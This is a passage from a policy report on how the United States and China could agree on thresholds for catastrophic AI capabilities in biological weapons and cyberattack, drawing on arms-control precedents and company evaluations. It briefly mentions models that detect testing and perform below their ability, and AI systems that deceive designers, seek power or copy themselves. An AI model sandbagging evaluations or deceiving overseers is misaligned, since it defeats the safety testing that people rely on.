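| Harm | "A model is dangerous if it helps beginners much more than a textbook does." | A good physics tutor would qualify. |
| People helped | "A model is dangerous if it speeds up work on nerve agents." | It might save an army chemist a week and be useless to a terrorist. |
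| Comparison without AI | "A model is dangerous if a beginner can learn from it how anthrax spreads." | An encyclopedia would qualify too. |
| Safeguards | "A model is dangerous if it guides a beginner through making a nerve agent." | The developer tests it with filters on, a critic tests it with filters off, and both are right. |
| Evidence | "A model is dangerous if it could help terrorists to make a virus." | One side cites a written exam and the other a laboratory trial, and neither has to accept the other's result. |
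| Duty | "A model that can guide a beginner through making a nerve agent is catastrophic." | Nobody has to do anything about it. |

The two governments are probably closest on whom the model must not help. Bessent talks about non-state actors, and the chair's statement from the World AI Conference in Shanghai called for cooperation against the abuse of AI by, in CISS's words, "terrorist organizations, extremist groups, and transnational criminal networks". Both descriptions leave out governments, which have the most capable weapons laboratories. The omission is large, but it makes agreement easier because neither side has to discuss its own weapons research.

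The draft sentence above refers to the people a model helps, so it doesn't work for a model that acts alone. For autonomous cyberattack or loss of control, the drafter would instead have to describe how much human direction remained.

The duty may be the hardest part to settle. Abiri (2026), in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, points out that an incident channel works only after something goes wrong, and argues that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. A definition of an incident wouldn't answer that question, because it would describe an event rather than what a model is capable of. A model could have a catastrophic capability for a year without causing any incident, and a fairly weak model could cause a serious one.

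Even the word "incident" has no agreed meaning yet. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether it means a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing it to close. Paul Triolo adds in the same article that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its big AI companies to report serious incidents. Until both governments have such a system, a duty to notify each other would have little practical effect.

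### Banning a purpose, as with biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, defines the biological agents it bans by their purpose rather than by a list of microbes. In Article I, states promise not to develop, produce or keep agents of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". This wording covers organisms that nobody had made in 1972. The United States and China both belong to the convention.

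Agreement was possible partly because the weapons seemed dispensable. President Nixon had given up the American biological weapons programme in 1969, when the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The convention also did not require inspections, which made it easier for the Soviet Union to accept.

The Soviet Union then expanded its biological weapons programme in secret. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government did not admit the military cause until 1992. A laboratory that studies anthrax to make a vaccine can look much like one that studies it to make a weapon, so a state that broke the rule could offer an innocent explanation.

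A ban based on purpose would be even weaker for AI models. In biology, quantity is at least some evidence of purpose, because nobody needs tonnes of anthrax to test a vaccine. The same model weights can help both a vaccine researcher and a poisoner, and the developer can always cite the research use. A purpose-based ban could support a narrower promise that nobody will train or adapt a model specifically to make biological weapons. Both governments could easily sign that, and Article I arguably covers such work already, but it would not apply to the general-purpose models that prompted the talks.

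### Listing the dangers, as with chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon. It also has three lists, called schedules, that determine which chemicals states must declare and open to inspection. Schedule 1 includes sarin, which has almost no peaceful use, and a state may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, a First World War poison gas that factories now use in bulk to make plastics. States can produce it freely, but must declare plants that make more than 30 tonnes a year.

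The chemical industry and the end of the Cold War both made the convention possible. Companies wanted to know which plants inspectors would visit and how their trade secrets would be protected, and they learned much of this from the lists.

The lists still missed important chemicals. Soviet chemists had secretly developed the Novichok nerve agents, which were not listed when attackers used one against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The members then added the Novichok families, but the change took effect only in June 2020. Chlorine isn't listed because it is too common, and international investigators have concluded that Syrian forces used it as a weapon. Both uses were illegal anyway under the broader ban, so the lists failed only as a guide to what inspectors should watch.

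A list is easier to adapt to software than a ban based on purpose. Negotiators could list tasks, such as guiding a beginner through growing a particular kind of virus or breaking into a power grid's control system, and attach a different duty to each. But every entry would need a test, because "breaking into a control system" could describe anything from guessing a password to defeating a well-defended network, whereas a chemist can establish that a sample is sarin. The public list should probably be less detailed than the tests, since a full account of which tasks matter most would help attackers.

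The other difficulty is speed, because the leading AI companies release several generations of models in 27 months. The chemical convention has a quicker procedure for technical changes, in which members approve a recommended change unless one objects within 90 days. A version for two governments could be faster still, though either could block an addition that was inconvenient for its own companies.

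### Setting a number, as with plutonium and missiles

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, calls 8 kg of plutonium a "significant quantity". That is roughly the amount for which it can't rule out that someone has made a bomb. Inspectors use the figure to plan their work so that they would notice in time if that much plutonium disappeared. It does not limit how much a country may own.

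Governments could accept such a figure because any competent laboratory can weigh plutonium and nuclear physics is the same in every country. The number can still be disputed. The US Department of Energy has said publicly that 4 kg is hypothetically enough for a bomb, half the IAEA's figure. The figure was also no help with material that inspectors never saw. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq worked on a bomb at undeclared sites while inspectors checked the material it had declared.

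Plutonium accounting works because a theft leaves less plutonium in the store, whereas copying a model leaves the original intact. A test score also isn't much like a measurement of mass, because it depends on the questions, the tools the model can use, and how hard the testers try. But the IAEA's caution in using its 8 kg figure for plutonium does apply to test scores. The IAEA holds that any amount near 8 kg deserves attention, without claiming that 8 kg is the smallest amount that makes a bomb. A test score could similarly be treated as a reason to examine a model more closely, rather than as proof that it is dangerous.

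The more useful precedent for a US-China text is the Missile Technology Control Regime, which the United States and its allies set up in 1987 to limit missile exports. Its strictest controls apply to missiles and drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. The weight was roughly that of a simple nuclear warhead, and the distance suited the compact regions where the members feared a war. China has never been a member, but it accepted both thresholds in an October 1994 joint statement with the United States. It promised not to export ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of reaching 300 km with 500 kg, and the United States agreed to lift sanctions it had imposed over Chinese missile sales to Pakistan.

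The word "inherently" settled a dispute over how to measure a missile's range. A missile flies further with a lighter load, so a seller could advertise a range just below 300 km with a heavy warhead, even though the buyer could fit a lighter one and reach much further. In the 1994 statement, American and Chinese diplomats agreed to judge the missile by what it could do after that simple change. They have therefore agreed before on a definition that depends on what a technology can do, including after an obvious modification. Similarly, if a user can easily remove an AI model's filters, the model should count as having whatever abilities it shows without them.

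People often build just below numerical limits, as they did with the missile limits. India and Russia, for example, advertised a range of 290 km for their BrahMos missile. An AI developer could likewise train a model to score just under a threshold, or release several weaker models that together do what one dangerous model could. The missile limits also covered things nobody had in mind in 1987, such as large surveillance drones, which the United States later decided to treat more leniently. The 1994 promise was about missiles, so Washington and Beijing kept arguing about parts and know-how. In 2001 Washington imposed new sanctions over alleged Chinese missile assistance to Pakistan, which Beijing denied providing.

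### Stating a principle, as with nuclear command

The 2024 statement that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons has no list, number or test, but CISS describes it as a clear red line. According to Brookings, the two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement because each already intended to follow the policy. The decision to use nuclear weapons was also rare, well understood, and already in the hands of the people making the statement.

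The principle is clear only in extreme cases. A machine that launched a missile on its own would violate it, but one that told a president to launch within four minutes might not. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute sees the principle as an important point of agreement, though both countries show signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries can't use the same words to justify different degrees of machine autonomy.

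A principle for commercial models would be easy to write. The two presidents could declare that no AI should help terrorists make biological weapons. But companies release new models every few weeks, and the declaration would not help anyone judge which ones comply. Unlike the nuclear statement, it would also depend on the companies, because the presidents don't decide which models DeepSeek or Anthropic publishes.

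A principle may still come first, since Chan thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future. The principle would then need an annex, which could follow the Chemical Weapons Convention in combining a broad rule for things nobody foresaw with a short list to show officials where to look. Each entry on the list could use the test of inherent capability that is applied to missiles, and a cautiously set score could trigger a closer examination, much as 8 kg does for plutonium.

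### What people from both countries have already signed

The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British-hosted summit in November 2023, along with 26 other countries and the European Union. It warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most significant capabilities of frontier models. It is particularly concerned with cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also mentions disinformation. Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, represented China, so the declaration, unlike the experts' texts, has the backing of both governments. It isn't legally binding. Of the six parts of a definition, it includes only a loose description of the harm and a weak duty, which gives developers a strong responsibility to test their models.

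At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers described severe risks in terms much closer to a threshold than the Bletchley Declaration did, including a model's ability to "meaningfully assist" non-state actors in making or using chemical or biological weapons. The United States signed the ministers' statement, but China took part in the summit without signing. Beijing may have objected to the forum more than the wording, but its acceptance of the Bletchley Declaration doesn't mean it will accept the Seoul text.

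Scientists have gone further than governments. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. MIRI notes that the Chinese researcher Yi Zeng signed it alongside the heads of leading American laboratories. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, have since produced more detailed texts.

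Participants in a dialogue in Beijing in March 2024 agreed on five red lines. Two of these are that no AI system should "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction" and that none should be able to "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm". The other three concern AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, or mislead their designers about whether they could cross the other lines. The signatories included Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, and the Canadian scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton.

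These sentences are far closer to a usable definition than the Bletchley text, but they have gaps. "Substantially increase" needs a baseline, and none is given. "Actors" could include a national weapons laboratory. "Serious" has no stated scale, so it could cover a loss to a village shop that would be trivial to a bank. Neither sentence mentions safeguards.

The next two statements dealt more with evidence and duties. In Venice in September 2024, the scientists called on governments to require a high-confidence safety case (a documented argument that a model is safe) before a developer deploys a model above agreed capability thresholds. They also wanted early-warning thresholds, which a model would reach before a red line. In Shanghai in July 2025, they asked for red lines that outsiders could verify and that took account of what a system tends to do as well as what it can do. Tendencies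 would matter for loss of control, because a model that can deceive its operators is less worrying if it almost never does so.

Russell and Yao signed all three statements, but they and the others signed as individuals, so their signatures don't commit the American or Chinese government. They do show that leading scientists from both countries could agree on specific sentences about weapons and cyberattack within a few days. Brian Tse, head of Concordia AI, told CNA that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ on "how risks are framed and prioritised".

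The scientists' texts are also joint, which is less common than one might expect. CISS and Brookings, for example, published their glossaries separately, according to the Chinese edition of the report by Xiao and colleagues. Separate glossaries help each side understand the other, but they don't contain wording that both have accepted.

### Fixed lines or graded levels

Liu Chong thinks fixed red lines are the wrong place to start. He directs a centre for science, technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), which is affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security. The South China Morning Post reported his proposal on 30 September 2026, days after the Washington summit, and *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안* (최) summarises it.

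Liu argues that AI changes too quickly for anyone to draw a clear line between safe and dangerous. Instead of abstract red lines, he wants a system in which the response gets stronger as the risk rises. It would begin with a common language for risk that governments, companies and researchers could all use. He gives three questions for it to answer:

- how much independent action by an AI system counts as dangerous autonomy;
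- which kinds of model behaviour count as a security incident;
- when developers should slow or stop training because the risk has grown.

He doesn't ask the two countries to adopt the same industrial policy or to share core technology or model parameters, which should ease American fears about leaks. The minimum arrangements for managing risk would continue even if the technological competition got worse. He also thinks a few leading companies shouldn't decide how the world governs AI, and he wants American companies to take the lead in disclosing risks because so many of their best models are closed. That demand suits China, whose companies publish more of their weights, though even when a model's weights are open, someone has to test it to find out what dangerous things it can do.

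The best reason to prefer several levels to a single line is that abilities grow by degrees. With a single line, a small difference in test scores could decide whether a developer has no duties or faces a ban. Developers would have a strong reason to keep their models just below the line, much as a missile with a range of 290 km stays under a 300 km limit. With levels, a modest rise in ability brings a modest duty, such as more testing, and officials get some practice before they face decisions with higher stakes.

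Graded systems can fail as well. After the September 2001 attacks, the American government introduced a colour-coded scale for terrorist threats. The national level never fell to either of the two lowest colours, people learned to ignore it, and the government dropped the scale in 2011. Officials can also be slow to use the top level. Japan first rated the 2011 Fukushima accident at 4 on the international scale for nuclear accidents, which runs from 1 to 7, and took a month to raise the rating to 7. An AI company about to release a profitable model would have at least as much reason to choose a low level.

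The economist Thomas Schelling made the classic argument for a fixed line, which is that limits in war hold best when they are simple. He thought "no gas" was a much easier rule to keep than "some gas", because under "some gas" countries would argue about how much, where and against whom. Everyone can see when a country breaks a rule of "none". The Straits Times describes proposals for rules of this kind from Melanie Sisson of Brookings and from Jiang. Sisson would let only humans start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would ban AI from deciding independently to use nuclear weapons and from attacking nuclear command systems autonomously.

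Schelling's argument for setting a limit at "none" works for conduct but not for capability. States can agree that no AI will launch a nuclear weapon, but they can't agree that no model will have any knowledge of biology, because every useful model has some. For a capability, they always have to decide how much to allow, which is the dispute that "none" was supposed to avoid.

This may also explain an apparent disagreement inside Liu's own institute. Li Yan (2026), who heads CICIR's institute for technology and cybersecurity, writes in HK01's *華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓* that the two countries could draw clear red lines around "high-risk conduct" and set up a system for risk warnings and incident reports. Li's lines apply to what people and systems do, while Liu mostly worries about drawing lines through a technology that changes quickly. The positions are compatible, but they suggest that Chinese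 experts close to the security services haven't yet agreed on one formula.

Liu's system would also need fixed points, because a level of risk at which developers must stop training is a red line, whatever the text calls it. The real difference is who can move the line and how easily. A graded system would be little better than no definition if each company could revise the levels as it went along. If the two governments set the levels in advance and both had to agree to loosen any of them, a company couldn't lower its own model's rating in the week before a release.

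The drafters should probably use at least two levels for catastrophic capabilities. The lower level would be an early warning that requires more testing and stronger safeguards, and at the higher level the developer would have to hold back the weights. The Venice statement and the Shanghai framework's yellow and red lines already point toward this structure, so neither side would have to present it as the other's idea. The flat prohibitions belong in a separate list of things that neither government will let an AI system do.

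## Setting the threshold for biological weapons

Biological weapons look like the easiest danger for the United States and China to define together. Both countries belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, which defines the weapons it bans by their purpose. Neither government would gain if terrorists learned to make such weapons, and a contagious disease released in one country could soon reach the other. Chinese and American scientists have also written rules on biological research together.

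Those rules are the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists, a set of ten principles for responsible research. According to the InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of science academies, the idea came from a paper that Tianjin University drafted in 2016 and China and Pakistan submitted to a conference of the Convention's members. Experts from Tianjin University, the InterAcademy Partnership and Johns Hopkins University in the United States wrote the guidelines in 2021. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2021) reported support from the US State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry. China formally sent the text to the United Nations that September (United Nations, *Letter dated 23 September 2021 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2021).

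The two countries were arguing bitterly at the time about the origins of Covid-19, as the South China Morning Post noted, so this is evidence that they can cooperate on biology when relations are bad. But the guidelines cover how scientists should behave, and nobody had to measure anything to agree on them. A threshold for AI models requires deciding how much help is too much, and help is hard to measure in biology.

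### The levels already in use

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the biological weapons thresholds of three American companies and finds that the lower ones mean much the same thing. All three concern substantial help to people with limited expertise or resources. The upper thresholds are harder to reconcile, and Google DeepMind has no upper one. The table adds a Chinese red line to the comparison.

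| Level | Who gets the help | What they could make |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | Novices | Known biological or chemical threats |
| OpenAI Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model does all the work | A highly dangerous new threat, if the user is an expert; unspecified if the model works alone |
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Known chemical or biological weapons |
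| Anthropic CB-2, April 2026 wording | Threat actors such as expert-backed teams | New weapons far more damaging than COVID-19 |
| Google DeepMind CBRN uplift level 1, September 2025 wording | Actors with low to medium resources | Unspecified; the extra harm must be severe |
| Shanghai-Concordia red line, July 2025 edition | Anyone | Harmful biological agents, known or new |

OpenAI's High level compares a model with the tools people had in 2021, before capable chatbots existed, and this fixed baseline is worth copying. If the baseline moved forward each year, every new model would look only slightly more dangerous than the one before, and no model might ever reach the level.

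The Chinese red line is the broadest. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes it as "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". A search engine arguably lowers those barriers too, so a drafter would have to specify how much lowering counts. The early-warning yellow line below it should be easier to reconcile with American practice, because *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) proposed it as a complement to company policies such as Anthropic's.

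None of the levels specifically covers help to a government's weapons laboratory. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs", but by April 2026 the example it gave was a team backed by experts (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic's upper level changed again a month later. In its April report on Claude Opus 4.7, the company conceded that many models already gave "significant help" to people working on new weapons if CB-2 was read literally. It said this reading missed the risk it cared about and that it would probably revise the text, which it did on 26 May. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party summary, a model now has to be able to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification. The new wording may well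 describe the danger better, but the change also shows how easily a company can revise its own threshold. A bilateral text that had copied the April wording would have been out of date within weeks.

### What 153 beginners did in a laboratory

The best public evidence on novices comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they worked without guidance on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. The virus used in the trial isn't known to cause disease. Seventy-seven participants could use the internet and the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the companies' safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet.

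Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which is no meaningful difference. AI users did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of those without AI, but that gap narrowly missed statistical significance. They also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 procedural steps that the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

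Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI could have lowered the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

Suppose the two governments had agreed that a model reaches the threshold when it doubles a novice's chance of success. The same data would give different verdicts depending on who had to prove what:

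| Rule for deciding | Result in the trial | Threshold reached? |
|---|---|---|
| A statistically significant gain on the core tasks | No gain | No |
| A best estimate of at least 2 | About 1.4 | No |
| At least a one-in-ten chance that the true figure is 2 or more | 90th percentile of about 2.1 | Yes, narrowly |
| A doubling that the 95% interval does not exclude | Upper limit of 2.62 | Yes |

The 2.1 is an approximation that assumes the uncertainty is roughly log-normal. Anterola and colleagues suggest a rule much like the one in the third row, but they would apply it to the whole process of making and using a weapon instead of a typical task. American and Chinese officials could therefore agree on the full wording about novices and doubling and still reach opposite conclusions because they had not settled the burden of proof.

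A larger trial would narrow the interval. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. The observed rates were much lower, which left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard calculation, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would need about 250 people in each group. Two governments could run a trial of that size occasionally, though not for every new model, to check whether cheaper tests predict what people manage to do in a laboratory.

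The trial also used mid-2025 models, and GPT-5 became available to participants only on 7 August, about two weeks before the end. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, because models have improved and people have become better at using them. But the trial was easier than real life in one respect, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain their own materials.

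One of the models in the trial was Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic was already treating as having reached CB-1. The trial doesn't prove Anthropic wrong, because it was too small and tested several models together. Anthropic had also acted as a precaution, because it could not rule out the capability. But a Chinese developer in the same position could cite the trial as a reason not to add safeguards, and the wording of CB-1 would not settle the argument.

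### What the companies' own tests add

Written tests give more alarming results than the laboratory trial. Human experts score about 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in virology experiments. Anterola and colleagues put GPT-4o at about 30% and GPT-5.5, a public model from April 2026, at about 52%, more than twice the experts' score.

Tests in which people plan work with a model's help show smaller gains. In Anthropic's trials, participants' written protocols scored 1.82 times as high with help from Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just short of the level of 2 the company had set in advance. Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful and made more critical errors. The samples were small and Anthropic gave no margins of error, so the decline may be noise. Some models also detect when they are being tested and may then perform below their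 ability.

The 2026 reports, known as system cards, mostly contain cautious findings. OpenAI called the biological uplift from GPT-5.5 "modest". Anthropic found no plan made with Mythos Preview that was both much improved by the model and likely to succeed. In June Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Sonnet 5 gave limited help to people who otherwise couldn't develop biological weapons. The companies are assessing their own products, but they don't seem to be simply explaining the danger away, because they have also imposed costly safeguards on the basis of uncertain results.

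Anterola and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the high test scores with the weak laboratory results. They treat an attack as a series of stages and multiply the chances of success at each stage to get the overall chance. If a beginner has a 50% chance of making a sound plan and a 1% chance of then doing all the practical work, the overall chance is 0.5%. A model that always produced a sound plan would raise the overall chance only to 1%, while a model that raised the chance of doing the practical work to 10% would raise it to 5%. Most written tests measure planning and knowledge, where models are already strong and have little left to add.

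This is some comfort, but it may not last. If an attacker has several ways to get through a stage, the chance of failing at that stage is lower than the chance that any one of them fails. Laboratory automation may also turn practical problems into software problems.

Anterola and colleagues could not produce a numerical threshold for biology. Their method multiplies the number of attacks by the chance of success and the harm each would do. There is almost no history of sophisticated biological attacks by small groups, so experts have to estimate all three numbers, and nobody can check the estimates against events. Cybercrime records cover thousands of real attacks, and Anterola and colleagues did propose a measurable minimum for cyberattack, although many people expect that domain to be harder to negotiate.

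### Writing a novice threshold and an expert threshold

The lower level could read:

> A model reaches the lower level if, with its safeguards off, it at least doubles the chance that people without specialist training could make a known biological agent able to kill more than 50 people, compared with the tools available in 2021.

And the upper level:

> A model reaches the upper level if, with its safeguards off, it could replace a leading specialist on a trained team working on a new biological agent able to kill more than a million people.

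The numbers are illustrative. The upper sentence leaves out COVID-19, which Anthropic used as its yardstick, because Chinese negotiators would probably see any mention of it as a reference to the dispute over the pandemic's origins.

The next table applies both sentences to models for which the companies have published a judgement. It assumes that a developer must act when it can't rule the capability out.

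| Model | Lower level | Upper level |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Included; OpenAI treats it as High | Not included; OpenAI's tests aimed to rule out Critical |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview | Included; Anthropic treats them as CB-1 | Not included, in Anthropic's judgement |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Included; Anthropic treats it as CB-1 | Outside reviewers want better tests |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Not included, in Google DeepMind's judgement of November 2025 | Google DeepMind has no such level |

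If the lower level instead required a laboratory trial showing a doubling, no model would cross it on these findings. The burden of proof therefore matters far more than the choice between "novice" and "basic technical background".

OpenAI had expected some successors of its o3 model to reach its High capability level, Fortune (2025) reported, and it treated GPT-5 as High in August 2025 while saying it had no "definitive evidence". Three months later, Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3 Pro below its own threshold. The models may have had different capabilities, or the companies may have required different amounts of proof. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), company frameworks also vary in how often developers test and in how much margin they leave between a test result and the threshold.

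Shanghai AI Laboratory published comparable results in July 2025 in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. It found no model over a red line, but could not rule out the yellow zone for most of the frontier models it tested on biology and chemistry. This is close to how OpenAI and Anthropic handle their lower levels. An agreement requiring developers to act unless they can rule out the danger would therefore follow existing practice on both sides. It is unclear whether the Chinese government would accept it, since most Chinese companies have published much less.

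There is less evidence on the upper level. MCNAIR, which reviewed Anthropic's biological assessment of Mythos 5.1, urged the company to develop new CB-2 tests with outsiders, run more tests on people, and commission independent assessments. The newest automated CB-2 test it knew of was the one Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4.8 in May.

#### People between the two levels

Neither sentence clearly covers a trained biologist who wants to make a known agent, though this may be the most likely kind of user. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had scientists among its members and tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s. It failed, and later killed people with sarin, a chemical weapon. A model that could have solved the problems the sect's biologists faced might have been far more dangerous than one that taught its novices basic laboratory skills.

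The drafter could replace "people without specialist training" in the lower sentence with a better phrase from Anthropic's report on Sonnet 5, people "who otherwise lack the ability to develop such weapons". This would include biologists who can't make such weapons as well as beginners. But testers need to recruit specific people, so an annex would have to specify the groups, perhaps novices and people with a master's degree in biology.

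#### The cost to open-weight developers

The lower level would burden many Chinese companies more than American ones. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI can release a model rated High once it has sufficient safeguards, but a developer that publishes its model's weights, as many Chinese companies do, can't rely on filters. Chinese officials might reasonably complain that an apparently neutral rule lets OpenAI keep selling GPT-5.5 but stops a Chinese company from publishing the weights of an equally capable model.

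Some Chinese developers already accept part of this difference. In November 2026, Concordia AI and Zhipu published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a companion to the Shanghai framework. It argues that an open-weight model should count as crossing a threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one. In the yellow zone, it recommends a restricted or staged release, such as offering the model only through an API while the developer decides whether to release the weights. American negotiators could propose the same rule and credit a Chinese company with it.

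Developers can also keep an open model below the threshold by removing hazardous material from its training data, a choice that a threshold based on capability would reward. Tse and colleagues consider this one of the most durable defences available, since users can't restore knowledge that a model never had, though they add that a user can still give the model the missing information later. American developers may be doing something similar. The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes that model's relative weakness on biological threats partly to Anthropic avoiding relevant training.

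Their framework would let the threshold depend on how well a society can withstand the harm, including whether companies that sell synthetic DNA check their customers' orders. This makes sense for a country deciding about its own risks, but it would not suit a shared definition, because an open-weight model that seemed tolerable in a well-defended country could do damage in another.

### Specialised tools for biological design

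Both draft sentences were written with chatbots in mind, but biologists also use biological design tools, AI models that can't hold a conversation but predict or design the structure of proteins and other molecules. The best known, AlphaFold, predicts the shape of a protein and has been very useful in medical research. Anterola and colleagues cite Jonas Sandbrink, who distinguishes chatbots, which mostly make existing knowledge easier to access, from design tools, which could change what people can make.

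The existing definitions could easily miss biological design tools. The three American state laws apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and universities and small companies build capable design tools with far less computation. Tse and colleagues limit their framework to general-purpose models. A novice threshold would also miss these tools, because a beginner would not know what to do with the output of a protein design tool. The upper threshold would cover a design tool only if officials interpreted "replace a leading specialist" broadly.

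President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with part of the problem by setting a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of the general figure. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A lower number would cover more tools, but most would be harmless, and Chinese negotiators already have reason to distrust limits on computing power. A better definition would describe what the tool can do, such as designing changes that make a disease-causing organism more dangerous, and require tests only of tools made for that kind of work.

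The boundary between the two kinds of model is also becoming less clear, because a general-purpose model can operate design tools for its user. Anterola and colleagues describe a project in which AI agents used AlphaFold and other tools to design 92 antibody fragments against the virus that causes COVID-19, and laboratory experiments validated them. This work was beneficial, but it shows that a chatbot may look weaker when tested alone than when it has specialist software. Testers should therefore assess a model together with the tools its users could easily connect to it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports a recent warning from international experts that better AI performance in pathogen design is lowering the expertise needed for misuse.

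### Test questions that governments can't share

Sheehan's worry that a test can reveal dangerous knowledge is especially serious in biology, because governments have learned about some of the problems a weapon-maker would face through secret defence research. If American officials shared their best test questions with the Chinese government, which the State Department suspects of weapons-related work, they would reveal what American scientists know. Chinese officials would have the same worry, and might take a very detailed American question as evidence of an American weapons programme.

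There is no trusted third party to hold the questions either. The Biological Weapons Convention has only a small support office, while the Chemical Weapons Convention has an international inspectorate and a network of approved laboratories.

Companies are secretive too. Outsiders can't replicate Anthropic's uplift trials, and OpenAI has not published its method for testing how models use biological tools. Chinese and American testers can both use public question sets such as LAB-Bench and WMDP-Bio, which the Shanghai framework prescribes. But developers can train on public questions, and Hong and colleagues point out that LAB-Bench doesn't measure the practical skill that most of their participants needed but lacked.

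Laboratory trials with harmless organisms are easier to share. Hong and colleagues published theirs after experts in biosecurity, virology and national security had reviewed the risks and authorised publication. American and Chinese scientists could run the same trial in both countries, with the same tasks and scoring, and compare the results openly, which would give them a common measure for the lower level. The upper level concerns work on new and more dangerous agents. Trials with harmless organisms are a much poorer substitute for that work, so each government would probably have to rely on tests that the other could not inspect.

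## Setting the threshold for autonomous cyberattack

Testers can measure a model's skill at cyberattack more directly than its usefulness to someone making a biological weapon. They can build a network of computers, let the model attack it, and delete everything afterwards. But the United States and China will probably find a cyberattack threshold harder to agree on than one for biological weapons, because both governments break into foreign networks and neither has offered to stop.

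### Why cyberattack is harder to negotiate

In February 2024, American agencies said that a Chinese state-backed group, Volt Typhoon, had got into American energy, water, transport and communications systems, apparently so it could disrupt them in a crisis. China denies this, and has accused the US National Security Agency of hacking a university in Xi'an. Both governments have renounced biological weapons by treaty, but neither has renounced cyberattack, so negotiators on each side would be protecting something their own government uses.

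Defenders also need the same skills as attackers. Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent two weeks using frontier models to look for weaknesses in a test copy of their own research platform. They found and fixed several, including one that let attackers impersonate other users. OpenAI admitted in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the safeguards on its GPT-6 Astra model would sometimes block legitimate defensive work. In biology, far fewer people need a model's help with the dangerous steps.

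Removing hazardous training data is also likely to work less well for cyberattack than for biology. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks attack skills increasingly emerge as a by-product of better programming and greater autonomy. A company could therefore cross a cyberattack threshold while only trying to build a better programming assistant.

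Finally, several models already on sale can attack a simple network on their own, and people can download at least one of them. A threshold at that level could limit only future releases.

### Helping an attacker, attacking alone and attacking unasked

A definition could cover any model that substantially helps a human attacker. This would address Bessent's worry about criminals, but it would also cover almost every good model, since a model that helps people write and repair programs helps hackers too. It would also require trials with people, as in biology, and the results would depend heavily on how skilled those people were.

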